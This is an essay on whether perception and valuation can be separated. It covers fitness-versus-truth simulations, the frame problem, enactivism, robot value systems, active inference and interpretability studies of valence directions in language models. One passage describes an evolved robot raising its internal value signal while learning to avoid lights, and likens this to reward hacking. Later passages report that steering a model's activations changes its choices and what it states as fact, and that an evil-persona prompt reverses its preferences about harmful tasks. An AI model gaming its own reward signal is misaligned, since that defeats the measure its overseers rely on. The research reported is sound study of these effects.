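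In the simulated contests that Hoffman and colleagues describe, strategies that tracked fitness routinely drove out strategies that tracked the truth. Accurate perception survived only when fitness rose or fell steadily with the quantity that the animal perceived. Fitness does not vary this way with many quantities, such as salt, since both too little and too much can kill. Hoffman and colleagues draw the very strong conclusion that even space, time and physical objects are part of the human perceptual interface and need not resemble anything in reality.

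*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, supports this view with a theorem about two strategies. An animal with the "Truth" strategy picks the most probable state of the world and acts on the fitness it would get there. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of each option over all possible states, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. The theorem shows that selection favours the Fitness-only strategy when both animals have the same senses and the same fitness function.

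Suppose a mushroom has a 60% chance of being edible, and picking it scores 1 if it is edible and −9 if it is poisonous. An agent using the "Truth" strategy treats the mushroom as edible and picks it, for an average score of −3. An agent using the "Fitness-only" strategy calculates that average from an accurate estimate of the chance of poison, and leaves the mushroom alone. The "Truth" agent does worse because it acts on a single best guess, which is also inadequate in control problems where errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. The example gives no reason to think that having a true posterior is a disadvantage.

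A defender of the interface theory could answer that an animal need not calculate a posterior. It could inherit a fixed response to each sensory state, and selection could adjust the responses until they matched the average fitness. This would work as well as calculating a posterior if there were only one fitness function and it never changed. But an animal with a second goal would need a second set of responses, whereas the same posterior would serve both goals.

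### Many goals, one perceptual system

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) argues for accurate perception using the example of a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were the frog's only goal, it could perceive very salty and nearly fresh pools as the same, because both would kill the eggs. But if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it has to tell the two kinds of pool apart.

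Berke and colleagues tested the idea by changing the simulations that had supported the interface theory. A resource came in 11 amounts, and each animal perceived every amount as either red or green. A perceptual system counted as accurate if one colour covered all the amounts below some threshold and the other colour covered the rest. Only about 1% of the possible systems qualify. Animals used their colours to choose between resources, those that collected more fitness had more offspring, and offspring inherited their parent's colours with occasional mutations. The animals faced different tasks, each with its own payoffs. An animal always knew which task it faced, but it had to perceive the amounts in the same colours in every task.

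| Tasks | Simulations in which an accurate system became the most common |
|---|---|
| One | 8% |
| Five | 12% |
| 2,000 | 97% |
| Two, nearly identical | 10% |
| Two, moderately different | 91% |
| Two, very different | 100% |

The variety of the tasks therefore matters as well as their number. Randomly chosen tasks often resembled one another, so accurate systems won most of the simulations only once there were about 200 tasks. Two tasks were enough when they were chosen to be very different.

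This is a fairly low standard of accuracy. An animal that perceives only "less" and "more" meets it, although it cannot tell most of the amounts apart. Two very different tasks probably tend to have their best payoffs towards opposite ends of the scale, and in that case an interface for those two tasks would also divide the scale at a single threshold between them. Berke and colleagues accept that the winning systems are still interfaces in the sense that selection acted only on their fitness. They also assume that similar amounts have similar payoffs, and would not expect selection to favour accurate systems if payoffs varied randomly from one amount to the next.

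Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* proves a more general version of the reply. If an animal must use one fixed perceptual system for all its tasks, and has enough capacity, the best system keeps every distinction that matters to at least one task and gains nothing from keeping more. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions the system needs but never reduce it. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task. In the general case, perception is accurate about whatever the animal's tasks depend on, which may be much less than the whole truth.

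In the wood, the food and pigment jobs together require a robot to tell all four kinds of mushroom apart. They were not enough to determine the robot's model, because a robot can recognise every kind of mushroom without knowing how often each one occurs. If the robot has room for only one distinction, Dalla Riva's formula compares the average squared difference in reward. With the original rewards and equal time on each job, this difference is 2 between an edible and a poisonous mushroom of the same colour, and 0.5 between a red and a brown mushroom that are equally edible, so the robot should keep edibility. Having several goals doesn't make the robot's perception neutral when capacity is short, because the goals with more at stake still determine what it keeps.

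These replies to Hoffman assume that perception stays fixed when goals change. Berke and colleagues say their argument depends on this, because an animal whose perception could change might use a different interface for each goal. The assumption is only partly true of people, because goals affect attention and rewards seem to affect how precisely people see.

For an artificial agent, the engineer decides whether the assumption holds. An encoder that receives the task along with the image can leave out whatever the current task doesn't need, but it must still be able to detect everything that any of its tasks requires. An agent with such an encoder could therefore learn a way of perceiving that favours none of its goals, even though what it represents at any moment depends on its current goal.

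## Whether anything can matter to a system with nothing at stake

The results on agents with many goals start from a finite list of situations that someone has already drawn up. A robot in a real wood has no such list. Its camera image contains countless things it could register, from the colour of a mushroom's cap to the angle of a twig, and few of them affect what it should do next. Enactivists are philosophers and cognitive scientists who study perception as part of how living things keep themselves alive. They think only a system with needs of its own can pick out the few things that affect what it should do. If they are right, an engineer could not build an agent by attaching values to a neutral perceiver, as the swap test imagines, and nothing could learn to perceive without already valuing something.

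### The frame problem

The enactive argument draws on a difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, when AI researchers wrote a robot's knowledge as sentences in logic. One rule might be that painting an object changes its colour, and another that moving an object changes its position. Suppose a robot paints a box blue and then carries it into the garden. It cannot conclude from these rules that the box is still blue, because moving an object could also change its colour without contradicting either rule. A programmer can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 such rules. This is the *frame problem* in its technical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved it by formalising the assumption that things stay the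 same unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers took up a broader version of the frame problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett imagines a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The designers build a second robot that tries to work out all the consequences of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still listing what to ignore.

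Relevance also depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it can now fill the cup, but it has also exposed a patch of shelf. The cup matters if the robot is making tea, and the shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for each kind of situation, but the robot would then have to recognise which kind it was in, using features it had already picked out as relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, called this a "regress of contexts". One reply is that people overlook things too, so a robot needs only rough shortcuts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that someone still has to decide what the shortcuts leave out.

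### Emotion as a filter

Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions solve this problem for people and animals, and Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* develops the idea. An emotion narrows what a person notices and considers before any reasoning starts. It acts quickly, often even when the person knows better, much as one of two equal lines can still look longer after someone measures them. People learn which situations call for which emotions, first as small children and later from stories and the people around them. A pilot, for example, learns to feel terror at a red light on the instrument panel.

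The proposal also explains some failures to make easy inferences. Seager describes a worker who was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out flammable vapour. It was too dark to see how high the water had risen, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He could easily have inferred that the flame might ignite the vapour, but apparently no fear drew his attention to this in time.

Seager concludes that "all perception is emotional perception", and suspects that animals first perceived values, such as danger or attractiveness. On this view, they perceived neutral properties later, as guides to the valuable ones. If so, perception would fail the description test. But the pilot terrified by a red light is a weak example, because a passenger who glanced into the cockpit would see the same light without terror. This suggests that seeing the light and fearing it are separate steps.

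Seager also accepts that nobody can yet explain how the brain directs emotions at what is relevant. The theory therefore identifies emotions as the filter without explaining how the filtering works. An engineer who decided to give a robot fear would still have to work out what it should be afraid of.

Having needs doesn't guarantee that a system registers the right features either. Seager cites an experiment in which researchers altered photographs of a volcano, foxes, bananas and other subjects so slightly that people could hardly tell. An image classifier that had recognised the originals labelled every altered picture a boletus mushroom. Seager takes this as a sign that the classifier uses strange categories of its own. But the male jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles made a similar mistake even though they had a lot at stake.

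### From relevance to needs

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, explain how enactivists get from relevance to needs. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. To act, a system must pick out the features of its surroundings that are relevant.
2. Features are relevant only in relation to goals or needs.
3. A system has goals or needs of its own only if it must keep itself going and could fail.
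4. An acting system therefore perceives its surroundings as good or bad for itself from the start.

A separate value module would come too late, because the perceiver would already have had to select what to pass on to it.

The third step relies on a theory of life. The parts of a living cell constantly produce one another, and the cell falls apart if they stop. Enactivists call this kind of organisation *autonomy*. They add *adaptivity*, the organism's ability to respond to signs that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive. A bacterium, for example, swims towards food and away from poisons. Food is good for it whether or not anyone is watching, and enactivists deny that the bacterium first registers the food neutrally and then rates it. Since robots that build their own bodies are hard to make, some researchers suggest giving robots self-sustaining habits, like smoking in people,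 which persists even though it harms the smoker.

The first two steps have good support, since the information a limited agent can safely discard depends on its goals. This dependence is enough for the agent's perception to fail the change test. A similar conclusion follows from the theory of telic states, which makes no reference to survival.

The third step of the argument is the weakest, because "relevant" can mean relevant to a task or important to the system performing it. Gills are relevant to gathering food, and the food robot registers them, but a poisoned diner makes no difference to the robot. Suppose an engineer builds two food robots with the same program. One runs on mains electricity. The other burns mushrooms as fuel, and poisonous ones would wreck its engine. Only the second has anything like a need for edible mushrooms, but both robots encode any given mushroom the same way.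 The need therefore doesn't affect which features the robot picks out.

An enactivist could reply that the shared program came from people with needs. The robots might also differ later if a new poison appeared in the wood, because an adaptive fuel-burning robot could detect damage to its engine and start looking for signs of the poison. But the other robot could also start looking for those signs if it received a penalty whenever a diner fell ill. This leaves the enactivist with only a claim about where standards of success come from.

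In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish the question of whether anything can matter to a system with nothing at stake from the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

| System | Evaluates its own behaviour while acting | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled examples | No | People's labels |
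| Controller with a target | Yes, by its current distance from the target | The designer |
| Reinforcement learner | Yes, including delayed consequences | The designer's reward function |
| Organism, on the enactive view | Yes | Its own need to survive |

Reinforcement learning is therefore closer to the enactive picture than most of AI, but Rafiee and Sutton think it still falls short because the reward comes from outside the agent.

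### Robots with built-in values

Some roboticists tried to give robots an internal standard by building in a *value system*, a circuit that signals how well things are going and strengthens behaviour that leads to a good signal. They took the idea from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain. In one model of learning to reach, the value system becomes active when the hand gets close to its target. The circuits that move the arm contain no values of their own, and the value system does not learn.

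In 1997 the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska asked whether such a value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine". These roboticists had rejected the idea of a central controller that follows rules fixed in advance, but the value system was a small controller of that kind. Rutkowska accepted that it might work in particular cases but argued that a more flexible robot would need a more general kind of value. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who recommended value systems in their textbook, saw a related trade-off. A very specific value system makes behaviour inflexible, while a very general one gives the robot too little guidance.

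Rohde and Di Paolo, at the University of Sussex, examined the idea in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation* using a simulated two-wheeled robot. It had one light sensor facing left and one facing right, and each detected only whether a light was in view. A program modelled on natural selection bred small neural networks to control the robot, favouring those that drove it to a light and also produced a signal that tracked how close it was.

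In the robot that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed in detail, this signal depended only on which sensors detected the light.

| Sensors detecting the light | Value signal | What the robot is usually doing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, or only the right | About 0 | Turning to find the light |
| Both | About 0.5 | Approaching the light |
| Only the left | About 0.8 | Circling the light |

The rule that light on the left is good and light on the right is bad works because of how this robot moves, and makes no sense out of context. The robot turns right until its left sensor detects the light, approaches from one side, and then circles with the light on its left. The signal followed the robot's progress closely, although neither sensor could measure distance.

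Rohde and Di Paolo then kept the signal's wiring fixed and evolved new strengths for the three connections from the sensors to the wheels, selecting those that produced the highest signal. The robot quickly got worse at finding lights, and after 50 generations it avoided them. The signal had only ever been higher when the light was on the left, and once the robot's movements changed, this no longer meant that the light was close. Rohde and Di Paolo call this change "semantic drift". It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the job that the score was meant to measure.

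Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an embodied value system is a contradiction in terms. If the system's signal depends on the robot's behaviour, the signal changes meaning when the behaviour changes. If the designer isolates the system and fixes the signal's meaning in advance, the system can work, and they accept that it does in tightly controlled robots. But a robot like that can never acquire new values.

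Their own procedure shows that a separate standard can work well. The program that bred the original robot scored it by its true distance from the light, a measure that held however the robot moved, and produced a robot that found lights. The value signal failed in the same role because it indicated distance only when the robot moved in one particular way. Reinforcement learning often combines a fixed reward with a value function that is updated as behaviour changes, so the value function can depend on behaviour without drifting in this way. The objection about new values remains, since the designer still chooses the reward.

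The robot's result on the swap test is unusual. An engineer can remove the value signal and the robot will still find lights, so valuation is a distinct part. But the engineer cannot keep the signal and replace the behaviour. A value system can therefore depend on the rest of an agent, even if the rest works without it.

In another experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo let the signal feed back into the network. Some of the robots needed it to find lights, but only because it passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's output. Activity that tracks how well an agent is doing may therefore have some other function, or none. The same may be true of signals of good and bad in language models.

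### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference is an attempt to describe perception and action with a single quantity. It builds on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping themselves in the states that are probable for their kind, such as being in water for a fish. *Free energy* measures the mismatch between the observations an agent expects and those it gets. The agent can reduce the mismatch by revising its internal model or by acting to bring about what it expected.

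When it plans, the agent chooses the sequence of actions π with the lowest *expected free energy*. The usual formula is

G(π) = −E[ln P*(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))].

Here o is an observation the agent might make if it follows π, and P*(o) is the probability of o under the agent's preferences. Q(s) is what the agent believes about the hidden state of the world before the observation, Q(s | o) is what it would believe afterwards, and D measures the difference between the two. Both averages are over the observations the agent predicts. The first term is low when the agent is likely to observe what it prefers, and the second lowers the total when the agent is likely to learn something.

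An engineer can convert ordinary rewards into preferences by making P*(o) proportional to exp(reward). Suppose the food robot gets +1 for adding an edible mushroom to its basket, 0 for adding nothing and −1 for adding a poisonous one. This gives preferred probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Looking one step ahead, the robot can either turn over the mushroom in front of it or stand still. Neither action adds anything to the basket, so the first term of the expected free energy is 1.4 for both. But turning the mushroom over reveals whether it is edible, which lowers the total for that action to 0.7, so the robot turns it over.

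The pigment robot gets the same reduction of 0.7 if its model includes edibility as a hidden state, even though gills make no difference to its job. The information term contains no preferences, but the robot's goal can still affect which observations it chooses.

Belief and desire are both probabilities here, but they remain distinct because evidence should change only the robot's beliefs. The robot believes that half the mushrooms in the wood are edible, and it should revise that figure if it keeps finding poisonous ones. If the same evidence lowered the preferred 67%, the robot would gradually lose its reason to gather food. For this reason, designers commonly store preferences in a separate list. An expectation that evidence cannot correct works like Millikan's shopping list, not like an inventory. Swapping the 67% and the 9% would turn this robot into the campsite robot without changing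 its beliefs about the wood. Active inference in this form therefore passes the swap test, and it also passes the change test if the hidden states stay fixed.

A design that really merged values and perception would have a serious fault, because the robot would overestimate the chance of whatever it preferred. Suppose the robot picked a mushroom without checking it and used its preferences as its initial belief about what it had picked. It would put the chance that the mushroom was edible at 67/(67 + 9), or 88%, when the true chance was 50%.

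Kiverstein and colleagues hope that active inference can give enactivism the mathematics it lacks. Their main example is a simulated bacterium, built by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, that could swim forwards or tumble to face a new direction. It swam when it expected to reach more food and tumbled when it expected to learn more. Some researchers identify positive valence with falling free energy and negative valence with rising free energy. If they are right, this agent had a continuous measure of how well it was doing.

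Even so, Kiverstein and colleagues raise several doubts. The mathematics also describes two pendulums that hang from the same beam and come to swing in time, so a system can minimise free energy without having needs. They therefore limit their claim to systems that choose between possible futures. But in most models of such systems, the designer has already listed the action sequences to choose from, and the frame problem is largely the problem of producing such a list. Kiverstein and colleagues expect that an agent's habits could narrow its options, but they leave the formal models to future research.

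They also worry that a simulated bacterium may be only a model of something with needs, since it takes in no food and does not have to maintain a body. Froese and Shigeru Taguchi had argued earlier that meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation, because the rules already determine what it will do. This argument seems less convincing, because a real bacterium would face the same objection if the laws of physics were deterministic, and adding random numbers to the simulation would not give the agent anything to lose.

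### Whether relevance can be computed

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the stronger claim that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms work out what is relevant. They use Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already defined the possible states and moves. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and relevant things share no common property that a program could search for. A program searching for the best set of features would first need a set of candidates, and choosing those raises the same problem. On their account, organisms escape this regress because staying alive gives them goals of their own. Jaeger and colleagues similarly argue that active inference presupposes goals, because it gives some observations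 more weight than others.

The obvious reply is that trained systems already pick out what is relevant without anyone listing it for them. VIBES learned to do this from reward, and Shen and colleagues' encoder does it from a written task. Seager's evidence against language models included an answer from GPT-3, released in 2020, that named Queen Elizabeth as president of the United States in 1600. Later models handle such questions easily, and the improvement did not come from giving them needs.

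Language models still make some errors of the kind associated with the frame problem. *ProRAC* (2025) tested them on reasoning about actions and found that they sometimes failed to update the states of relevant objects. But an occasional failure is poor evidence that the task is impossible for an algorithm, especially since the worker with the cigarette lighter made a similar error.

Jaeger and colleagues can accept all of this. They allow that algorithms can imitate the selection of relevant features, but say that a training objective still supplies the frame from outside, if only indirectly. On that view, no achievement by an artificial agent could be evidence against their claim, and we can learn little from the claim about what such an agent can perceive.

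Organisms face the same regress, since they also have limited time and finite brains. Evolution has presumably given animals some starting biases that stop it, and designers and training do the same for artificial agents. Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Gödel's proof that any sufficiently complex and consistent formal system leaves some truths unprovable. The comparison may count against a complete theory of relevance, but animals don't have one either. An algorithm could be incomplete in this sense and still pick out relevant features as well as any animal.

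### An agent with a history but no needs

Enactivists also emphasise history, because an organism's past affects what its surroundings mean to it. Pae (2026), in *Same World, Differently Given*, built a simple agent to show how the past could affect perception itself. The agent moves around a 23-by-7 grid and observes the eight cells around it, and its observations are noisier on the left of the grid than on the right. It receives no reward from the environment and learns by predicting its next observation.

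The agent has a slowly changing internal state of 12 numbers, which Pae calls its "perspective". A *gate* uses these numbers to stretch and shift the code for each new observation:

code = (1 + γ) × raw code + β,

where γ and β depend on the perspective. Pae first trained the rest of the agent, then froze most of it, including the basic encoder and the part that chooses actions. Only the gate and the slow state continued to learn.

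Some agents then went through 50 normal episodes, 50 with disturbances and 50 more normal ones. During a disturbance, the observations made the left of the grid look less noisy and the right look noisier, although the grid itself stayed the same. Pae measured how readily the slow state changed, on a scale where 0 means it didn't change.

| Disturbances | First 50 episodes | Last 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
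| None | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Only in the middle 50 episodes | 0.278 | 0.228 |
| Throughout | 0.293 | 0.263 |

The slow state became less open to change in every group, and the drop was largest in agents whose disturbances had come and gone, though results varied widely between runs. Pae also encoded the same 25 observations twice, once with the slow state the agents had after the disturbances and once with the slow state set to zero, and the codes differed. The gate's settings also differed before and after the disturbances.

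Much of this result follows from the gate, which Pae designed to let the agent's past alter its codes. The experiment also shows that the agent learned to use the gate. The before-and-after comparison of the gate's settings covers only agents that experienced disturbances, and the gate was still learning throughout, so ordinary training may have caused some of the change. The agents' behaviour stayed broadly the same, which is unsurprising because the part that chose their actions was frozen.

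None of this shows that anything mattered to the agent. Early training steered it towards the more predictable side of the grid, which counts as valuation on a broad definition. Pae describes those regions as "safer", but nothing in the grid could harm the agent. Unusual observations changed the agent's codes while its goals stayed the same, so a perceptual system can depend on its past without depending on values.

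A closer test of the enactive idea would give the agent something to maintain. Rafiee and Sutton suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned skills. An experimenter could then show the same observation to two otherwise identical agents, one with a full battery and one with a nearly empty battery. If only the code of the agent with the low battery emphasised the route to the charger, that agent's perception would depend on its current need. The experiment still could not show whether running out of power would be bad for the agent, because an engineer could produce the same codes by entering a false battery reading.

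## How language models represent good and bad

Researchers have found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether things are good or bad, even though these models have no battery to keep charged or body to protect. Altering these patterns can change what a model does. If one of them were a distinct evaluative part, an engineer might be able to replace it without changing the rest of the model, as the swap test requires. For a language model, perceiving means working out its situation from text, including what a user wants, whether a sentence is grammatical or how much a watch costs.

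### Training a model and steering it

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The training signal depends only on the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the model isn't rewarded for good outcomes. Anything the resulting *base model* can recognise therefore passes the learning test, although the people who wrote the text had their own values.

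Developers then usually train the base model on sample conversations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. In *preference training*, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kind they prefer. One method trains a separate *reward model* to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's answers. Another, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), needs no reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

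Each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers look for a *direction* in these lists, often by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of text and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and they averaged (5, 2) for cheerful passages and (1, 2) for gloomy ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the first number tracks mood and the second does not. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running. Adding half of it, (2, 0), to the gloomy average gives (3, 2), which is halfway to the cheerful one. If steering changes the model's behaviour, the direction affects what the model does rather than merely correlating with mood.

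### Being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something like a value function in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Another language model wrote the player's part, so the researchers could choose when the player worked out the rule. They split the first paragraph the player wrote after working it out at the point where the player satisfied the rule, for example by writing a dash. They then subtracted Qwen's average activations before that point from its average activations after it, when success was assured. The *value axis* is the average of these differences over all the conversations.

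The axis also worked for 25 rules not used to build it. Its AUROC was above 0.95, which means that it ranked a random token from after the rule was satisfied above a random token from before more than 95% of the time. This result alone does not rule out a simpler signal, such as position in the paragraph, because the tokens after the dash always come later.

Results from other tasks make that explanation less likely. On competition mathematics problems, activity along the axis was lower in solutions where the model changed course with a word like "Wait", and it dropped sharply just beforehand. Steering upwards made this backtracking less common, and steering downwards made it more common. Activity was also higher for correct code than for the same code with its lines shuffled, and steering upwards produced shorter programs with fewer comments. The value axis affects how Qwen works, whereas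 Rohde and Di Paolo's robot could find lights without its value signal.

Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word from a list. The value along the axis was highest on that word in 21% of trials before training, roughly chance, and in 36.2% afterwards, although nothing in the training referred to the axis. The trained models also wrote code with fewer comments when they had to use the word they were trained to pick in variable names, perhaps because their confidence about the word extended to the program.

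Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in the course it has already taken, rather than how desirable a word is. In ten of the trained models, the preferred word scored highest on the axis in 35.9% of trials when it was the model's own answer, up from 24.1% before training. When the word was only an option in the user's list, the figure barely changed, from 19.3% to 20.2%. Steering a listed option upwards on the axis also did not make the model choose it more often.

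A second direction, the *boundary axis*, comes from comparing the paragraph that first satisfied the rule with the paragraph written after the player had received approval for it. After preference training, activity along this axis rose on the preferred word both in the list and in the answer. Steering an option upwards along the axis increased how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%. The boundary axis therefore seems closer to representing how good an option is, or at least how likely it is to earn approval.

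Reversing the value axis would do little to give Qwen new goals. The model would presumably keep the same goals and lose confidence whenever it made progress towards them. Most of this evidence comes from one small model, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a different method might have produced a different axis.

Such directions may already exist before preference training and reinforcement learning. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained language models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. Reaching the set square emoji brought a reward, and reaching the card index emoji brought a punishment. The activations for rewarded and punished moves gave two nearly opposite directions, which lined up with positive and negative emotions. Steering along them changed how cheerful and confident a model sounded and how often it backtracked, even in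 a copy that had not been trained in the maze. The effects remained when the researchers swapped which emoji brought the reward. They conclude that reward training used a direction that pretraining had already produced.

### The same task under another persona

A direction can predict what a model will choose without being evaluative. If a model avoids harmful requests, for example, a direction that only detects harm will predict its choices well. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference with ice cream, which a system can represent as cold or as good. They count a representation as evaluative only if it predicts the model's preferences, changes when those preferences change, and affects what the model chooses.

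Researchers gave Gemma-3-27B many pairs of tasks, recorded which task in each pair it chose, and used those choices to fit a score to each task. They then looked for the direction in the model's activations that best predicted the scores. Its predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the scores of tasks left out of the fitting, and at 0.83 when the topic of those tasks was also left out.

To test the second requirement, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's persona. Harmful tasks normally scored 4.52 points lower along the direction than harmless tasks on the same topics. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher than the harmless ones. As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of score to a separate model that only encodes text. Its scores for harmful tasks rose under the evil prompt but stayed below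 those for harmless tasks, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the reversal. The steering results met the third requirement. When the researchers pushed one task up along the direction and the other down, the model chose the first about 99% of the time. When they reversed the push, it chose the first about 1% of the time.

This is some of the best evidence that a language model represents value in addition to the features that usually go with it. It also resembles a successful swap, because the model can read the same tasks and take on very different preferences about them. But the new preferences came from the prompt, not from an engineer replacing a part. A robot that looks up its actions in an enormous table can also take a new goal as input without having a separate evaluator.

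The direction is also hard to treat as a replaceable part. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that tracked preferences on familiar tasks, so removing one might leave the others. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar direction predicted the model's choices, but steering along it did not control those choices. When the researchers changed that model's character through further training instead of a prompt, the original direction was almost useless for predicting the new character's preferences.

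Good and bad may become important at different stages of processing. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small models sets of sentences, such as one about being accepted onto a doctoral programme, one about being rejected, and a neutral one that mentioned only an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, a layer at a time, to find where this most affected the model's response. The effect typically peaked 14–27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53–66% for good news. The early peak might reflect distinctive words like "rejected". The measure of a negative response included neutral words such as "okay" and "noted", so it partly measured a lack of warmth. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) also found that pain and pleasure could be distinguished perfectly from a model's earliest layers, but recognising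 what a sentence is about could be enough for that.

### Two zones and identical text

In these experiments, the text usually gives some reason to rate one thing above another. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, removed that reason by using places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They built a valence direction by contrasting short passages about states such as serenity and relief with ones about states such as dread and frustration. The model then "visited" each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about each visit. They steered the model along the valence direction during visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

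The model tended to choose the zone where the steering had been positive and avoid the one where it had been negative. Its descriptions of the zones partly explain why. It described flickering lights and oppressive silence under negative steering, and birdsong and a brook under positive steering. Changing the valence therefore changed what the model reported as fact, as well as its tone. The model did not misperceive the zones, since they were only names and it had to invent everything about them, but the result shows how easily valence can affect a description.

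In a second version, the model wrote all its passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the same text again, with steering on only during the passages about one zone and off when it chose a zone. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Because the text was the same with and without steering, only these stored results differed. In one example, steering raised the odds of choosing the steered zone from about 6:1 to about 34:1.

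Five of the seven models, all but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed robust effects of this kind. The effect reversed in those five when they were asked which zone to avoid, so steering had not simply made them more likely to repeat a zone's name. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects in these models than the valence direction did. The hidden effect also appeared when the model read only the names of the zones and wrote no descriptions.

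Berg and Kaiser also asked the models to repeat their first passage about a zone word for word. Accuracy stayed about the same at every steering strength in five models but fell in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. This supports a limited kind of separation, because steering could change how attractive a zone was without damaging the model's memory of the text about it. But repeating a passage is an undemanding test of perception, and Berg and Kaiser did not check whether steering changed other beliefs about the zone, such as how brightly lit it was. The result is therefore only partial evidence that perception passes the change test.

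The training history is clearer evidence of two stages. Berg and Kaiser compared four versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive points in training. The valence direction was almost identical in all four, including the base model. Its hidden effect on choice was nearly absent in the base model, grew slightly after training on sample conversations, and reached roughly its final size only after preference training with DPO. Pretraining seems to have taught the model to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant situations, and preference training seems to have connected that distinction to its choices. If so, the model could represent valence before using it to value anything, much as a person can recognise that a restaurant review is favourable without wanting to eat there.

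Pleasant or unpleasant descriptions in the visible text also affected the base model less, so it might have lacked a general ability to answer questions about what to choose, not just a connection between valence and choice. But the version trained on sample conversations could presumably answer such questions, and its choices were still affected much less than those of the version trained with DPO.

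### Whether the value belongs to the zone

If steering gave the model something like a bad experience in a zone, its own visits should affect its choice more than someone else's. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model while it read about her visits. In three models, this affected the model's own choice 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much as steering during its own visits did. The ratio changed with the wording of the question, but no model consistently gave its own visits more weight.

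In another version, the model and Maya both visited the zones in the same conversation. Steering the model's visits had a somewhat larger effect on its own choice, and steering Maya's visits had a larger effect on the choice it predicted for her. The researchers also asked about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Steering shifted the model's prediction for Sam at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice.

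Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a value of the zone, which affects predictions about anyone who has to choose. This resembles the view that a perceiver can represent goodness or badness as a feature of the thing itself. The names-only version is especially interesting because it contained no warm light or birdsong to make one zone better. If the model stored only that the zone was good, a neutral description would leave out what it had represented, and the representation would fail the description test. But the steering direction came from passages full of ordinary detail, so it may also have carried some neutral content.

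The predictions about Sam also have less interesting explanations. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model may have failed to keep track of what Sam could know. It may also have predicted similar tastes for everyone, which would be reasonable when nothing in the conversation suggested otherwise. Gilg and colleagues show that a model can represent the same task as good for one persona and bad for another, so it does not always represent value as a fixed property of a thing. A better test would tell the model that Maya enjoys what the model represents as bad, then check whether steering shifted the model's own choices and its predictions of Maya's choices in opposite directions.

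### When moral value affects other judgements

People can tell that a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models can also do this. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they mentioned cheap or expensive objects in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

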